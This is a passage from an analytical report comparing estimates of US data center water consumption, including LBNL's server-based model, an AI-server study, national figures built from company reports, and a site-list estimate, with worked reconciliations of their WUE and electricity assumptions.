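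But on-site generation can move the water use to the data center's own community. The example site with 100 MW of IT load draws 1,051 GWh a year. A wet-cooled combined-cycle plant on the site would consume about 740 million liters a year to generate that electricity, more than the 438 million liters that the data center uses directly at a WUE of 0.5. If the plant used the public water supply, the town would have to supply both the plant and the data center.

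Masanet notes that the original 2011 definition of WUE includes water evaporated on site to produce energy. An analyst who uses a WUE measured this way and then applies an EWIF to the same electricity would count the on-site power plant's water twice.

### Whether to add indirect water to direct water

The main argument for counting indirect water is that it makes up 75% of Guidi and Dominici's total, and still 63% if hydropower is counted as using no water. Leaving it out would make any cooling system that saves water on site look better than it is, however much electricity it needs. It would also hide differences between places. Guidi and Dominici point out that most of Virginia's data center water use comes from generating electricity, so reviewing only cooling permits there would miss the larger part.

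The argument for counting this water separately from on-site cooling water is that the two come from different places and affect different people. Ren told Vermont legislators in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (2026) that on-site cooling water comes mainly from public water systems, and Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts the public share at 97%. Most of this water is drinkable, and the town has to treat it and pipe it to the site. Power plants mostly use untreated water, often from a different river basin, so their consumption seldom affects the data center's local supply. Homes and factories also use electricity that takes water to generate, so comparing a data center's combined total with a household's tap water alone is misleading.

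Adding direct and indirect water together also hides how uncertain the indirect figure is. Operators can meter direct water, but the two accounting choices for reservoirs can together change the hydropower part of indirect water about twentyfold. Masanet recommends that studies estimating both report them separately, which lets readers see when reducing one increases the other. If the example site replaced towers that gave it a WUE of 1.0 with dry coolers that raised its PUE by 0.1, on a grid with an EWIF of 2, water consumption in the town would fall by 876 million liters a year, while power plants elsewhere would consume 175 million liters more.

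## National estimates modelled from server stocks

One way to estimate national water use is to count the country's servers, work out how much electricity they use, and multiply that by a WUE. LBNL did this in its December 2024 report, which Congress requested as an update of the laboratory's 2016 study. Counting equipment avoids relying on utilities' forecasts, which can include planned data centers that haven't yet chosen a power supplier. But few operators publish their electricity use, so LBNL has to estimate most of the inputs from market research and expert advice.

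The estimate covers all US data centers, from server closets to hyperscale campuses. It leaves out Bitcoin mining, which used about 70 TWh of electricity in 2023 according to a federal estimate that LBNL cites.

### From shipments to electricity

LBNL starts with the number of servers shipped to US buyers each year, which it gets from the market research firm IDC. Shipments stayed around 3 million a year until 2016 and passed 6.5 million in 2022. IDC also tracks shipments of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

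LBNL estimates the number of servers in use by adding up recent shipments, going back one server lifetime, which it puts at 4.4 years until 2019 and 5.7 years by 2023. This gives 14 million installed servers in 2014 and 21 million in 2020. LBNL projects almost 37 million in 2028, including 8 to 12 million AI servers.

Next comes the electricity each server uses. Servers rarely draw the full power on their specification sheet, called rated power, so LBNL calculates an average:

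**average power = operating power × share of time operating + idle power × share of time idle**

LBNL assumes that AI servers draw 70% of their rated power when operating and 20% when idle. The 70% is based on measurements of servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, which drew about 78% of rated power while training AI models. LBNL lowered the figure because commercial servers run a mix of lighter and heavier work. It also assumes that training servers operate 80% of the time and that inference servers, which run finished models for users, operate 40% of the time. An H100 server rated at 10.2 kW would therefore average about 6.1 kW if used for training and 4.1 kW if used for inference.

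By this method, US servers used nearly 100 TWh in 2023, including more than 40 TWh used by servers with GPUs. Storage and network equipment brought IT electricity use to roughly 126 TWh. Cooling and power losses, at an average PUE of 1.4, brought the total to 176 TWh.

### From electricity to direct water

LBNL divides the servers among nine types of data center, using IDC's data on how many racks each type contains. Hyperscale and colocation centers held 20% of servers in 2014 and 74% in 2023. LBNL assumes that servers with AI chips are split evenly between hyperscale centers and large colocation centers.

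LBNL then inferred how each type of data center is cooled from sales of cooling equipment. The market research firm Dell'Oro Group supplied manufacturers' annual revenue in North America for each main way of rejecting heat. Dividing that revenue by the typical cost per megawatt gives a rough estimate of the capacity sold. Industry experts helped break these broad categories into specific designs, and LBNL used an optimization program to find the mix that best fit both the sales data and the experts' advice.

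An error in this mix of cooling designs could change the water total a lot. In Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's table, direct water use ranges from almost zero to 1.9 liters per kilowatt-hour of total electricity, depending on the design. Moving a tenth of the sector's electricity from air-cooled chillers to cooling towers would therefore add about 0.19 liters per kilowatt-hour to the national average, which is half of LBNL's estimate for 2023.

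The WUE for each type of data center, cooling system and location comes from the simulations described earlier. LBNL lists 965 weather stations, somewhat fewer than expected from its number of simulations.

Industry experts reviewed the simulated values, and LBNL adjusted them against the PUEs and WUEs that companies report until they fell within the expected ranges. Because of this adjustment, agreement between LBNL's estimate and company data is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate.

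LBNL warns that it may still underestimate water use at data centers that combine outside air, evaporative assistance and an air-cooled chiller. Its simulations show almost no water use at these sites because they rarely need to spray water, but some hyperscale operators report 0.1 to 0.3 liters per kilowatt-hour for similar systems. Using 0.2 for these systems would raise the median WUE for all hyperscale centers by 25%, from 0.32 to 0.40.

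### Direct water in 2014, 2023 and 2028

LBNL's results for direct consumption are:

| Year | Billion liters | Billion gallons | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 21.2 | 5.6 | All data centers |
| 2023 | 66 | 17.4 | All data centers |
| 2028 (projected) | 60–124 | 16–33 | Hyperscale centers only |

US data centers directly consumed about 48 million gallons of water per day in 2023. Their indirect consumption was about 12 times as large, at nearly 800 billion liters for the year.

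Direct water consumption tripled between 2014 and 2023, about as fast as electricity use, which rose from around 60 to 176 TWh. Over the same period, the share of water consumed by data centers that organizations run for themselves fell from 64% to 12%. Hyperscale and colocation centers accounted for 84% in 2023.

The 2028 projection of 60–124 billion liters leaves out all colocation and enterprise data centers, which the 2023 total of 66 billion liters includes. The low end of the projection is therefore not evidence that total water use could stop growing.

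LBNL's projections imply that the whole sector will consume roughly 150 to 280 billion liters of water in 2028, two to four times the 2023 total. LBNL's text does not give this figure, but it can be estimated by multiplying projected electricity use (325 to 580 TWh) by projected average WUE (0.45 to 0.48 liters per kWh, up from just over 0.36 in 2023).

LBNL defines WUE per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity, but its published averages seem to use total electricity, so this calculation multiplies WUE by total electricity. Dividing the 66 billion liters for 2023 by 176 TWh of total electricity gives 0.375 liters per kilowatt-hour, close to the stated 0.36, while dividing by 126 TWh of IT electricity gives 0.52. The 2014 figures also fit total electricity much better (0.35 liters per kilowatt-hour). If the 2028 averages are per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity, the sector's total would be about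 130 to 200 billion liters.

Because of this mismatch, anyone who multiplies LBNL's average of 0.36 by IT electricity, as the definition of WUE requires, would get about 45 billion liters for 2023, almost a third less than LBNL's own total.

LBNL's past projections are also a reason for caution about its current ones. Its 2016 report projected that, if trends at the time continued, data center electricity use would stay flat until 2020. LBNL now estimates that use from 2018 to 2020 was higher than in any of that report's scenarios, because none of them accounted for the growth of AI. The report also extrapolated the power draw of the largest servers over 13 years to 20 kW in 2020, about twice what the most powerful servers on the market drew.

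### The 2026 electricity update

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updates LBNL's electricity estimates with newer shipment data. It puts US data center electricity use at 192 TWh in 2024 and 649 TWh in 2030 in its reference case, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. It does not estimate direct or indirect water use, and mentions water resources only as a subject for future research.

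The update also lowers the estimate of electricity use in 2023 from 176 TWh to about 168 TWh, a figure implied by the 14% growth that Smith and colleagues report from 2023 to 2024. The main reasons are lower reported GPU shipments and new assumptions about inference servers. Industry experts told LBNL that these servers sit idle more than it had thought, because operators need enough of them for the busiest hours. The update therefore assumes that they run at 20% of capacity in 2030, instead of 40%.

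The next table shows each scenario's assumptions and its 2030 electricity use. The last column is an illustration that doesn't come from LBNL. It assumes that data centers keep using 0.375 liters of direct water per kilowatt-hour of total electricity, as in 2023.

| Scenario | Electricity in 2030 (TWh) | Direct water at 0.375 L/kWh (billion liters) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 649 | 243 |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | 217 |
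| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | 249 |
| AI chips last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 | 221 |
| Inference servers use more power | 782 | 293 |
| All low assumptions together | 521 | 195 |
| All high assumptions together | 843 | 316 |

The inference scenario has the largest effect of any single change. It raises both idle power and the utilization of inference servers from 20% to 30%. If training accounts for a fifth of AI server power, as Smith and colleagues assume for 2030, these changes raise the average AI server's draw from about 36% to 46% of its rated power, matching the 28% increase they report.

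No good public data show which case is closer. Some industry experts told LBNL that idle power could reach 50% of rated power at sites where users expect quick answers, since operators may keep servers in a more active state to avoid delays. A hardware architect at a large chip maker confirmed the original 20% but did not confirm that it holds when customers manage the servers.

Chip shipments are also uncertain. IDC has cut its forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, partly because manufacturers are moving to fewer, more powerful chips. The reference case is probably somewhat too high because it assumes that every custom AI chip in IDC's worldwide count goes to a US data center, although Google offers computing time on its own chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method in early 2025 and projected only about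 430 TWh for 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute this lower figure to different assumptions about shipments.

### Why water per kilowatt-hour may change

If water intensity stayed constant, direct consumption in the reference case would reach about 243 billion liters (64 billion gallons) in 2030, 3.7 times the 2023 total. Actual consumption could be much higher or lower because most of the new electricity would go to AI servers, which may be cooled quite differently from the servers of 2023.

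LBNL's 2024 projection uses a higher water intensity of 0.45 to 0.48 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the same electricity would take 292 to 312 billion liters. LBNL expected the increase partly because more servers would be liquid-cooled, and it assumed that cooling towers would be the standard way to remove their heat. Its WUE for evaporative assistance may also be too low, as described above.

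Water intensity would fall if new AI sites used dry coolers. Masanet notes that cooling racks with warm liquid could substantially lower the WUE (water used per kilowatt-hour of IT energy) of future AI data centers, which matters most when AI accounts for much of the projected growth.

Two extreme cases show how much the total depends on that choice. In the 2030 reference case, AI servers use about 357 TWh, or 55% of data center electricity. Smith and colleagues estimate a PUE of 1.136 for AI facilities, so cooling and power losses would bring this to roughly 405 TWh. Both cases assume that the remaining 244 TWh still takes 0.375 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. If every AI server had a dry cooler with evaporative assistance, at the 0.14 liters per kilowatt-hour given by Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, the sector would consume about 150 billion liters. If they all had chillers and cooling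 towers, at 1.75 liters, it would consume about 800 billion.

Neither extreme is likely, because Microsoft and Oracle are planning AI sites that evaporate no water for cooling, while Amazon and Meta are building some that do. The fivefold gap between the extremes is still much larger than the 1.6-fold gap between LBNL's lowest and highest electricity scenarios, so better forecasts of chip shipments alone would do little to narrow the range of water estimates.

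### Xiao and colleagues' estimate for AI servers

*Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) projects that AI servers alone will use an average of 731 to 1,125 billion liters of water a year from 2024 to 2030, depending on how fast the industry grows. Direct use makes up 29% of the total and indirect use 71%, so direct use would be about 212 to 326 billion liters a year if these shares hold in every scenario.

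Xiao and colleagues also start from a stock of servers, but they estimate it from chip-packaging capacity. Top AI chips need an advanced packaging process called CoWoS, which the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC controls almost exclusively. Xiao and colleagues use TSMC's packaging capacity, the number of chips per wafer and an assumed eight GPUs per server to estimate how many AI servers the industry can build. They then assume that 53% of the servers go to the United States.

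Their five scenarios vary packaging capacity, power per server and how quickly buyers adopt new models:

- The mid-case has packaging capacity growing slightly after 2026 and power per server rising with chip size.
- In the low-demand scenario, both grow more slowly.
- The low-power scenario keeps the mid-case's capacity but assumes more efficient servers.
- The high-application scenario combines efficient servers with higher capacity, on the theory that cheaper computing leads people to use more of it.
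- In the high-demand scenario, capacity, power per server and adoption of new models all rise faster.

Lowering the assumed US share from 53% to 30% cuts estimated water use by 43%, and raising it to 70% increases the estimate by 32%. LBNL avoids most of this uncertainty by buying shipment data for the United States, but outsiders can't freely check those data. Xiao and colleagues chose public sources and published their code so that others could reproduce the result.

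To estimate where the servers would be, they added up the floor area of current and planned large data centers belonging to Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Tesla in each state, and assumed that the distribution would stay the same until 2030. They calculated PUE and WUE for each state's climate using an approach based on Lei and Masanet's model. Since they didn't know which cooling systems the sites would have, they averaged the best and worst practice they considered achievable.

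That average explains why their direct water estimate is so high. Their mid-case happens to use almost the same amount of electricity as LBNL's total for 2023, which makes the two easy to compare:

| | All data centers, 2023 (LBNL) | AI servers, yearly average for 2024–2030 (mid-case) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 176 | 174 |
| Direct water (billion liters) | 66 | 249 |
| Indirect water (billion liters) | About 800 | 611 |
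| Direct liters per kWh | 0.375 | 1.43 |
| Indirect liters per kWh | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Xiao and colleagues assign almost four times as much direct water to each kilowatt-hour as LBNL does. Their best practice would cut direct water by 86%, to about 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour, and their worst would raise it by 88%, to about 2.7. LBNL's figure is much closer to the best practice. Their mid-case is the midpoint between the two extremes, which is a reasonable placeholder when nothing is known about the cooling but isn't evidence of what operators have installed. With LBNL's value, the mid-case's direct water would fall from 249 billion liters to 65 billion, and its combined total would fall by about a fifth.

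Part of the difference may also come from what each study counts. Xiao and colleagues lower WUE partly by reducing "concentration water loss", which seems to mean blowdown. If so, their direct figure includes some water that goes to the sewer instead of evaporating. At four cycles of concentration, though, blowdown is only a third of evaporation, so it can't account for most of the gap.

The range of 731 to 1,125 million cubic meters is an annual average over seven years, although PEESE, the research group that led the study, describes it as water use "per year by 2030". The mid-case value of 860 million multiplied by seven equals the study's total of 6,020 million for the whole period. Water use in 2030 would be higher than the average because the number of servers grows throughout. If use rose by an equal amount each year from almost nothing in 2023, the 2030 value would be 1.75 times the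 average, or about 1,500 million cubic meters in the mid-case.

### Savings from siting and cooling

Xiao and colleagues also calculated how far water use could fall below or rise above the mid-case. The table gives the change in combined direct and indirect water use over the seven years.

| What changes | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the servers | −52% | +354% |
| Cooling, building and server efficiency | −32% | +36% |
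| Mix of power plants on the grid | −2% | +2% |
| All together | −86% | +392% |

The best-case siting scenario places all the servers in the quarter of US grid areas with the lowest water use per kilowatt-hour, and the worst case places them in the quarter with the highest. The study recommends Texas, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota, which combine low water use with less water scarcity and plenty of wind or sun. West Coast states have low carbon emissions but high water use, mainly because of evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. How much of that evaporation to assign to electricity is disputed, and the water savings from siting could be much smaller under a method that assigns less.

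They would also be hard to achieve. Texas might have to supply 74 to 178 TWh for AI servers, while all its renewable plants currently generate 139 TWh. Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota have few data centers today and would need better network connections. Xiao and colleagues call the best case extremely challenging.

The savings from cooling are more certain because they mostly concern direct water. Best practice cuts the combined total by about 30% by using outside air where possible, turning off chillers more often, and losing less water to drift and blowdown. Direct water makes up 29% of the total, and cutting it by 86% accounts for about 25 percentage points of the reduction. The rest comes from using less electricity. Most of the remaining efficiency gain comes from using servers better, so that fewer sit idle.

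Xiao and colleagues modeled wider use of advanced liquid cooling as more immersion cooling, which reduced water use by only 2.4%. The earlier comparison of cooling designs would suggest a small saving if cooling towers still reject the heat. A study that paired liquid cooling with dry coolers would probably find a much larger saving.

### Separating AI from other computing

Analysts usually estimate AI's part of a sector total by multiplying the total by AI's share of electricity, but the result depends on which electricity they count. The next table applies three versions of this calculation to LBNL's 2023 total and to the illustrative 243 billion liters for 2030.

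| AI servers as a share of | 2023 | Direct water (billion liters) | 2030 | Direct water (billion liters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total electricity | 23% | 15 | 55% | 134 |
| IT electricity | 32% | 21 | 75% | 182 |
| Server electricity | 40% | 26 | 84% | 204 |

The figure in the first row is too low for most purposes because it divides the AI servers' electricity by a total that includes cooling, which leaves some of the cooling water unassigned. Dividing by IT electricity instead fixes this and matches the definition of WUE. Dividing by the electricity of all servers also assigns AI a proportional share of the water for storage and network equipment. That makes sense for the fast networks that link AI chips, but less so for disks that store e-mail and video.

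The AI share of electricity is itself an estimate. LBNL's revision lowered its 2023 total by about 8 TWh, and nearly all of that must have come from AI servers and their cooling, so the servers alone would have used closer to 33 TWh than 40. For 2030, the share ranges from 53% in the scenario with fewer chips to 59% in the scenario with higher inference power.

Researchers also define AI servers differently. LBNL includes some servers that have no AI chips but were bought for AI work, while Xiao and colleagues count only top-tier servers. Xiao and colleagues' assumptions also imply that an AI server averages about 48% of its rated power, compared with 36% in LBNL's reference case for 2030, so the same servers would use a third more electricity in their model.

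All three rows of the table assume that AI servers use as much water per kilowatt-hour as other servers. This was an acceptable approximation when both were in similar buildings, but it will become less accurate if AI sites use different cooling. In the two extreme cases for 2030 described earlier, AI servers would account for 38% of the sector's direct water use with assisted dry coolers and 89% with cooling towers, even though they would use the same amount of electricity in both.

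## National estimates from company reports and site lists

Analysts can also build a national figure from what operators report about their own water use, or from a list of data centers and their power capacity. Han and colleagues used company reports for 2024, while Guidi and Dominici used a list of sites for the 12 months to March 2026. Company reports are useful because they include metered water. Microsoft, for example, takes its withdrawal figures mainly from utility bills. But companies choose what to publish, so analysts must fill the gaps with assumptions. Neither estimate separates AI from other computing.

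### What 12 companies reported for 2024

Han and colleagues collected data from five hyperscale and seven colocation companies. They estimate that the hyperscale companies account for about 86% of the IT electricity used by US hyperscale centers, and the colocation companies for about 22% of the IT electricity used by colocation centers. They number the companies instead of naming them, but some are recognizable from their figures.

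| Company | IT electricity (TWh) | Water consumed (billion liters) | WUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale-1 (Google) | 20.4 | 23.1 | 1.13 |
| Hyperscale-2 (probably Microsoft) | 7.8 | 3.0 | 0.38 |
| Hyperscale-3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.14 |
| Hyperscale-4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.36 |
| Hyperscale-5 (probably Amazon) | 16.0 (assumed) | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| All five hyperscale companies | 57.6 | 31.5 | 0.55 |
| All seven colocation companies | 14.8 | 9.6 | 0.65 |

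The averages are total water consumption divided by total IT electricity, so large companies count for more. Google accounts for about 73% of the five hyperscale companies' water consumption but 35% of their IT electricity. Without Google, the average WUE would fall from 0.55 to 0.22. None of the five is close to 0.55, so the average is a poor guess for any single hyperscale center. WUE varies just as widely among the colocation companies, from 0.06 to 1.28.

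### How complete the company data are

Few of the 12 companies publish everything needed to calculate a US value. Google reports water use by location, so Han and colleagues could add up its US sites. But it reports electricity only as a North American total that includes offices, so they assumed that data centers used about 96% of that total, the same as their share of Google's electricity worldwide.

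Hyperscale-2 reported withdrawing 5,789 million liters of water and consuming 3,136 million in North America, again including offices. Han and colleagues assumed that data centers consume 75% of the water they withdraw and offices 10%. Under those assumptions, the data centers withdrew 3,934 million liters and consumed 2,951 million. Dividing that consumption by the company's reported WUE of 0.38 gives 7.8 TWh of IT electricity, or 9.0 TWh with cooling and power losses.

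Microsoft itself reported using 16.6 TWh in North America. Han and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inconsistent reporting. The 16.6 TWh matches the figure for the year to June 2024 in Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Its data also show that in the following year, the US data centers Microsoft owns used only 56% of the company's North American electricity. Leased data centers probably used much of the rest, and the reported WUE may not cover them, which could explain the discrepancy.

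Microsoft has also revised its water figures. It now puts North American consumption in the year to June 2024 at 4,023 million liters, 28% more than the figure Han and colleagues used. It attributes the revisions to previously unreported water volumes and a new estimation method.

Hyperscale-5 publishes its WUE but not its electricity use. Han and colleagues assumed that its US IT electricity was 120% of the average for the three largest of the other companies. They argue that this assumption has little effect, because raising the company's electricity use to Google's level would change the hyperscale average by less than 5%.

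If the company is Amazon, newer data suggest that it may be much larger than that. TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* reports that Amazon's data centers used 2.5 billion gallons (9.5 billion liters) worldwide in 2025, at 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour. If both figures cover the same sites, they imply about 79 TWh of IT electricity. If half of that was used in the United States, Amazon's US data centers used about 40 TWh. Using 40 TWh in the 2024 average would lower the hyperscale WUE from 0.55 to about 0.42. The correction for 2024 should be somewhat smaller, since Amazon grew between 2024 and 2025.

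For three colocation companies with many sites abroad, Han and colleagues assumed a US share of 20% or 50%. This share affects each company's weight in the average, but each company's WUE is still a worldwide figure, so the average partly reflects foreign climates and cooling choices.

### From 12 companies to the whole country

Dividing each group's consumption by its share of IT electricity gives an approximate national total for 2024:

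**31.5 / 0.86 + 9.6 / 0.22 ≈ 37 + 44 ≈ 80 billion liters**

Han and colleagues' own central estimate is almost the same, at 21.0 billion gallons (79 billion liters). Their range of 73 to 86 billion liters reflects only uncertainty about electricity use.

The 12 companies account for about half of the 80 billion liters. Most of the rest, about 34 billion, comes from colocation companies. This is the weakest part of the estimate because those companies are outside the sample. Their IT equipment uses about 51 TWh of electricity. If their average WUE were 0.3 liters per kWh instead of 0.65, the national total would be about 62 billion liters, and if it were 1.0, about 98 billion.

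The estimate also leaves out water use at enterprise centers and other small facilities, because Han and colleagues set the WUE of these facilities to zero to be conservative. The facilities use about 17 TWh of IT electricity. A WUE of 0.55, which is plausible given the estimate Masanet cites for midsize enterprise centers, would add about 9 billion liters.

LBNL's total for 2023, which includes small facilities, is 66 billion liters. Growth explains most of the difference between this total and Han and colleagues' total for 2024, because the two estimates imply similar water use per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity, 0.52 liters in LBNL's and 0.53 in Han and colleagues'. The estimates aren't independent, because Han and colleagues took their national electricity figures from LBNL, which had adjusted its WUEs to company reports.

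Han and colleagues report a larger gap. They put LBNL's equivalent estimate for 2024 at 15.5 billion gallons (about 59 billion liters), 26% below their own, because they multiplied LBNL's average WUE by IT electricity. That WUE seems to be based on total electricity, and multiplying it by total electricity gives 71 to 92 billion liters, which eliminates the gap.

The company data conflict with Xiao and colleagues' estimate for AI servers. Han and colleagues calculate that the baseline in that study corresponds to a national average WUE of 1.58 in 2024, which is higher than the WUE of any of the 12 companies. AI servers could have more water-intensive cooling than the rest of a company's fleet, but their average is unlikely to exceed even that of the companies that rely most on cooling towers.

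### Consumption and withdrawal in 2030

Han and colleagues project water use to 2030 by extending the growth rates in LBNL's 2024 report. IT electricity grows by 21 to 29% a year at hyperscale centers and by 23 to 32% at colocation centers. They combine this growth with three assumptions about WUE:

| Yearly fall in WUE | Consumed in 2030 (billion gallons) | Withdrawn in 2030 (billion gallons) | Consumed in 2030 (billion liters) |
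|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64–115 | 81–147 | 240–433 |
| 5% | 47–84 | 60–108 | 177–319 |
| 10% | 34–61 | 43–78 | 128–230 |

The paper rounds the first row to 60–110 billion gallons consumed and 80–150 billion withdrawn. These amounts would be 4 to 7% of all the water consumed from US public supplies, but only 0.6 to 1.1% of the water withdrawn for them, because most other customers return most of their water. Han and colleagues use the annual figures mainly to help estimate the capacity that water systems need on peak days.

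If WUE falls by 5% a year, water use after six years is 26% lower than it would be with no improvement. A 10% yearly fall makes it 47% lower, but total consumption still grows in both cases. WUE would have to fall by 18 to 24% every year to keep consumption at its 2024 level. Microsoft's Phoenix data centers cut their WUE by 23% in one year, and Priest and Solomon say the company is applying the same changes at its other sites with direct evaporative cooling. However, part of that reduction came from correcting overcooling, which an operator can do only once.

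A 5% yearly improvement is closer to what companies have promised. One large company aims to cut its water intensity by 40% between 2020 and 2030, a target that Han and colleagues place between their 5% and 10% scenarios. The total cut does fall between the totals in those scenarios, but it is spread over ten years instead of six, so it equals a 5% cut each year.

Han and colleagues' growth rates may be too high. They project 411 to 731 TWh of IT electricity in 2030, while the reference case in LBNL's 2026 update implies about 476 TWh. If WUE stayed at its 2024 level, 476 TWh would mean water consumption of about 280 billion liters (74 billion gallons), in the lower part of their range.

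### An estimate from 472 sites

Guidi and Dominici started from a list of 472 US hyperscale data centers with a combined power capacity of 20,041 MW. They then calculated direct water consumption in three steps:

1. They assumed that the sites draw 66% of their capacity on average. Over 8,760 hours, this comes to 116 TWh a year.
2. They divided by a PUE of 1.25 to get 92.7 TWh of IT electricity.
3. They multiplied by a WUE of 0.8, which gives 74 billion liters.

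The only site-specific data are location and capacity. Guidi and Dominici took the WUE from earlier literature and applied it to every site, so their estimate assigns the same water use per kilowatt-hour to a site with cooling towers as to one with dry coolers. They acknowledge that regional differences in their direct estimate therefore reflect where capacity is, not how sites are cooled.

Their low and high scenarios give 17 and 160 billion liters. Most of this nearly tenfold range comes from WUE, which they vary from 0.2 to 1.5. Other researchers can rerun the published code but can't check the list, because it contains commercially sensitive data.

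### Why the site list gives twice as much water

Han and colleagues' data imply that hyperscale centers consumed about 36 billion liters in 2024, about half of Guidi and Dominici's 74 billion. The next table shows how changing one input at a time leads from the lower figure to the higher one.

| Change | IT electricity (TWh) | WUE | Water (billion liters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 2024 | 67 | 0.55 | 36 |
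| Add growth to the year ending March 2026 | 89 | 0.55 | 49 |
| Use Guidi and Dominici's electricity | 93 | 0.55 | 51 |
| Use Guidi and Dominici's WUE | 93 | 0.8 | 74 |

Growth between the two dates accounts for about a third of the gap, based on Han and colleagues' middle growth case. After adjusting to the same date, the two electricity estimates differ by only about 4%, which is reassuring because one is based on server shipments and the other on the capacity of individual sites. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from using 0.8 instead of 0.55.

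Guidi and Dominici's other assumptions matter less and partly offset each other. Their PUE of 1.25 is higher than the five hyperscale companies' average of 1.11, so they probably underestimate IT electricity. With both company averages, their sites would consume about 57 billion liters. However, data centers may draw less than the assumed 66% of their capacity. Han and colleagues mention 50% as a common assumption, which would cut the estimate from 74 to 56 billion liters if nothing else changed.

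Guidi and Dominici compared their estimate of 74 billion liters with company reports. Google, Microsoft and Meta together reported about 25 billion liters, and scaling this up by the three companies' share of capacity gave a broadly consistent total. This scaling assumes that the remaining capacity uses as much water per megawatt, and the result implies that the three companies have about a third of the total capacity.

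The second condition is doubtful because Amazon is one of the largest omitted operators. If the other two-thirds all had Amazon's reported WUE of 0.12, the total would be about 32 billion liters. That is too low, since some of them use far more water than Amazon, but it shows that the comparison can't confirm a WUE of 0.8. Company data support a total of about 50 to 57 billion liters for these sites better than 74 billion.

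### What the 2026 reports add

Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's water consumption rose by 34% in 2025 and its electricity demand by 37%. Its water use per kilowatt-hour therefore fell by only about 2%, a smaller drop than in either of Han and colleagues' scenarios that assume improvement.

Microsoft's North American water consumption rose by 15% to 4,619 million liters in the year to June 2025, while its electricity use there rose by 26% to 20.9 TWh, so it consumed about 9% less water per kilowatt-hour. Amazon says that water use at the data centers it owns fell by 2% in 2025 even as the company expanded.

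The national average water usage effectiveness (WUE) depends on how fast each company grows as well as how much each improves its own WUE. If Amazon and Microsoft grow faster than Google, the average will fall even if no company changes its cooling. Google's slow improvement has the largest effect on total water consumption because Google consumes more water than the other four hyperscale companies combined.

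Microsoft's report also gives water and electricity use by location, which Changemakr's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* describes as a first for the company. It covers 11 US locations, including these six:

| Location | Electricity (TWh) | Withdrawal (million liters) | Liters withdrawn per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 0.95 | 981 | 1.03 |
| Quincy, Washington | 1.38 | 1,292 | 0.94 |
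| San Antonio, Texas | 1.44 | 420 | 0.29 |
| East Wenatchee, Washington | 0.30 | 51 | 0.17 |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 2.15 | 264 | 0.12 |
| Boydton, Virginia | 3.11 | 362 | 0.12 |
| All 11 US locations | 11.68 | 4,031 | 0.35 |

Phoenix and Quincy account for 56% of the water but only 20% of the electricity. Quincy withdraws more than five times as much water per kilowatt-hour as East Wenatchee. Both are in central Washington, so the difference probably comes more from cooling design than from climate. Guidi and Dominici apply one WUE to every site, which hides differences like these even within a single company.

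The table also updates the WUE of 2.24 that Microsoft gave for Phoenix in 2022. If PUE there is still 1.22, the sites now withdraw about 1.26 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity, and their consumption must be lower. Better controls explain part of the decrease, and newer buildings with different cooling may explain some of the rest.

### What operators do not disclose

Microsoft reports by location, but each location is a metropolitan area or regional cluster that can contain many buildings with different cooling systems. Google publishes water use for each location but not electricity use, so outsiders can't calculate a WUE for any of them. Four of Google's 23 US locations are air-cooled, so the average WUE of the other 19 must be higher than the overall average of 1.13, but the published data don't show how much higher.

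Microsoft's location table covers only data centers it owns. The US locations account for 56% of its North American electricity use and 55% of its water withdrawal. The remainder includes leased data centers, offices, and sites outside the United States. Landlords may also report the leased buildings, so adding tenants' and landlords' totals could count some water twice. Han and colleagues mostly avoid double counting because they use company data only to calculate average WUEs, which they multiply by separate electricity totals for hyperscale and colocation centers.

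Company reports usually give only annual totals, which don't show water use on peak days. Han and colleagues recommend that operators also publish peak withdrawal, consumption and discharge for each site.

Companies also define their figures differently. Hyperscale-5 bases its WUE on withdrawal, so Han and colleagues multiplied it by 0.75 to make it comparable with the other companies' figures. Outside checks are limited too. The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's worldwide water totals for the latest year, but not the regional and location figures that a US estimate needs.

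Subtracting replenishment from a company's water consumption would understate its data centers' water use, because replenishment projects don't change how much water the data centers evaporate. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says that the company's projects, spread over 97 watersheds, replenished about 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78% of its freshwater consumption.

Better data would probably require regulation. ITIF argues that no accurate national figure exists, partly because nobody collects data from individual data centers nationally. It recommends that states require disclosure for each facility in a standard format. Investor pressure has achieved little so far at Google, where proposals for more disclosure on climate and water failed at the 2026 annual meeting, according to ESG Dive.

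## State and regional figures, and why they do not scale to the nation

Rivers, aquifers and water utilities are regional, so a state needs its own estimate of how much water its data centers use. Lawmakers are already acting on such estimates. Masanet counts more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data center water use introduced since January 2025.

Dividing a state's water figure by the state's share of the country's data centers can give a badly wrong national figure, even if the state figure is right. The figures for Texas and New Mexico have other problems too.

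### The Texas figures for 2025

The most widely quoted figure is that Texas data centers consume 25 billion gallons (95 billion liters) of water a year. It comes from the Houston Advanced Research Center (HARC), a nonprofit. According to HARC's *Texas Data Center Boom Could Consume Up to 161 Billion Gallons* (2026), the figure covers cooling and electricity generation. The Texas Tribune (2025) puts it at 0.4% of the state's water use.

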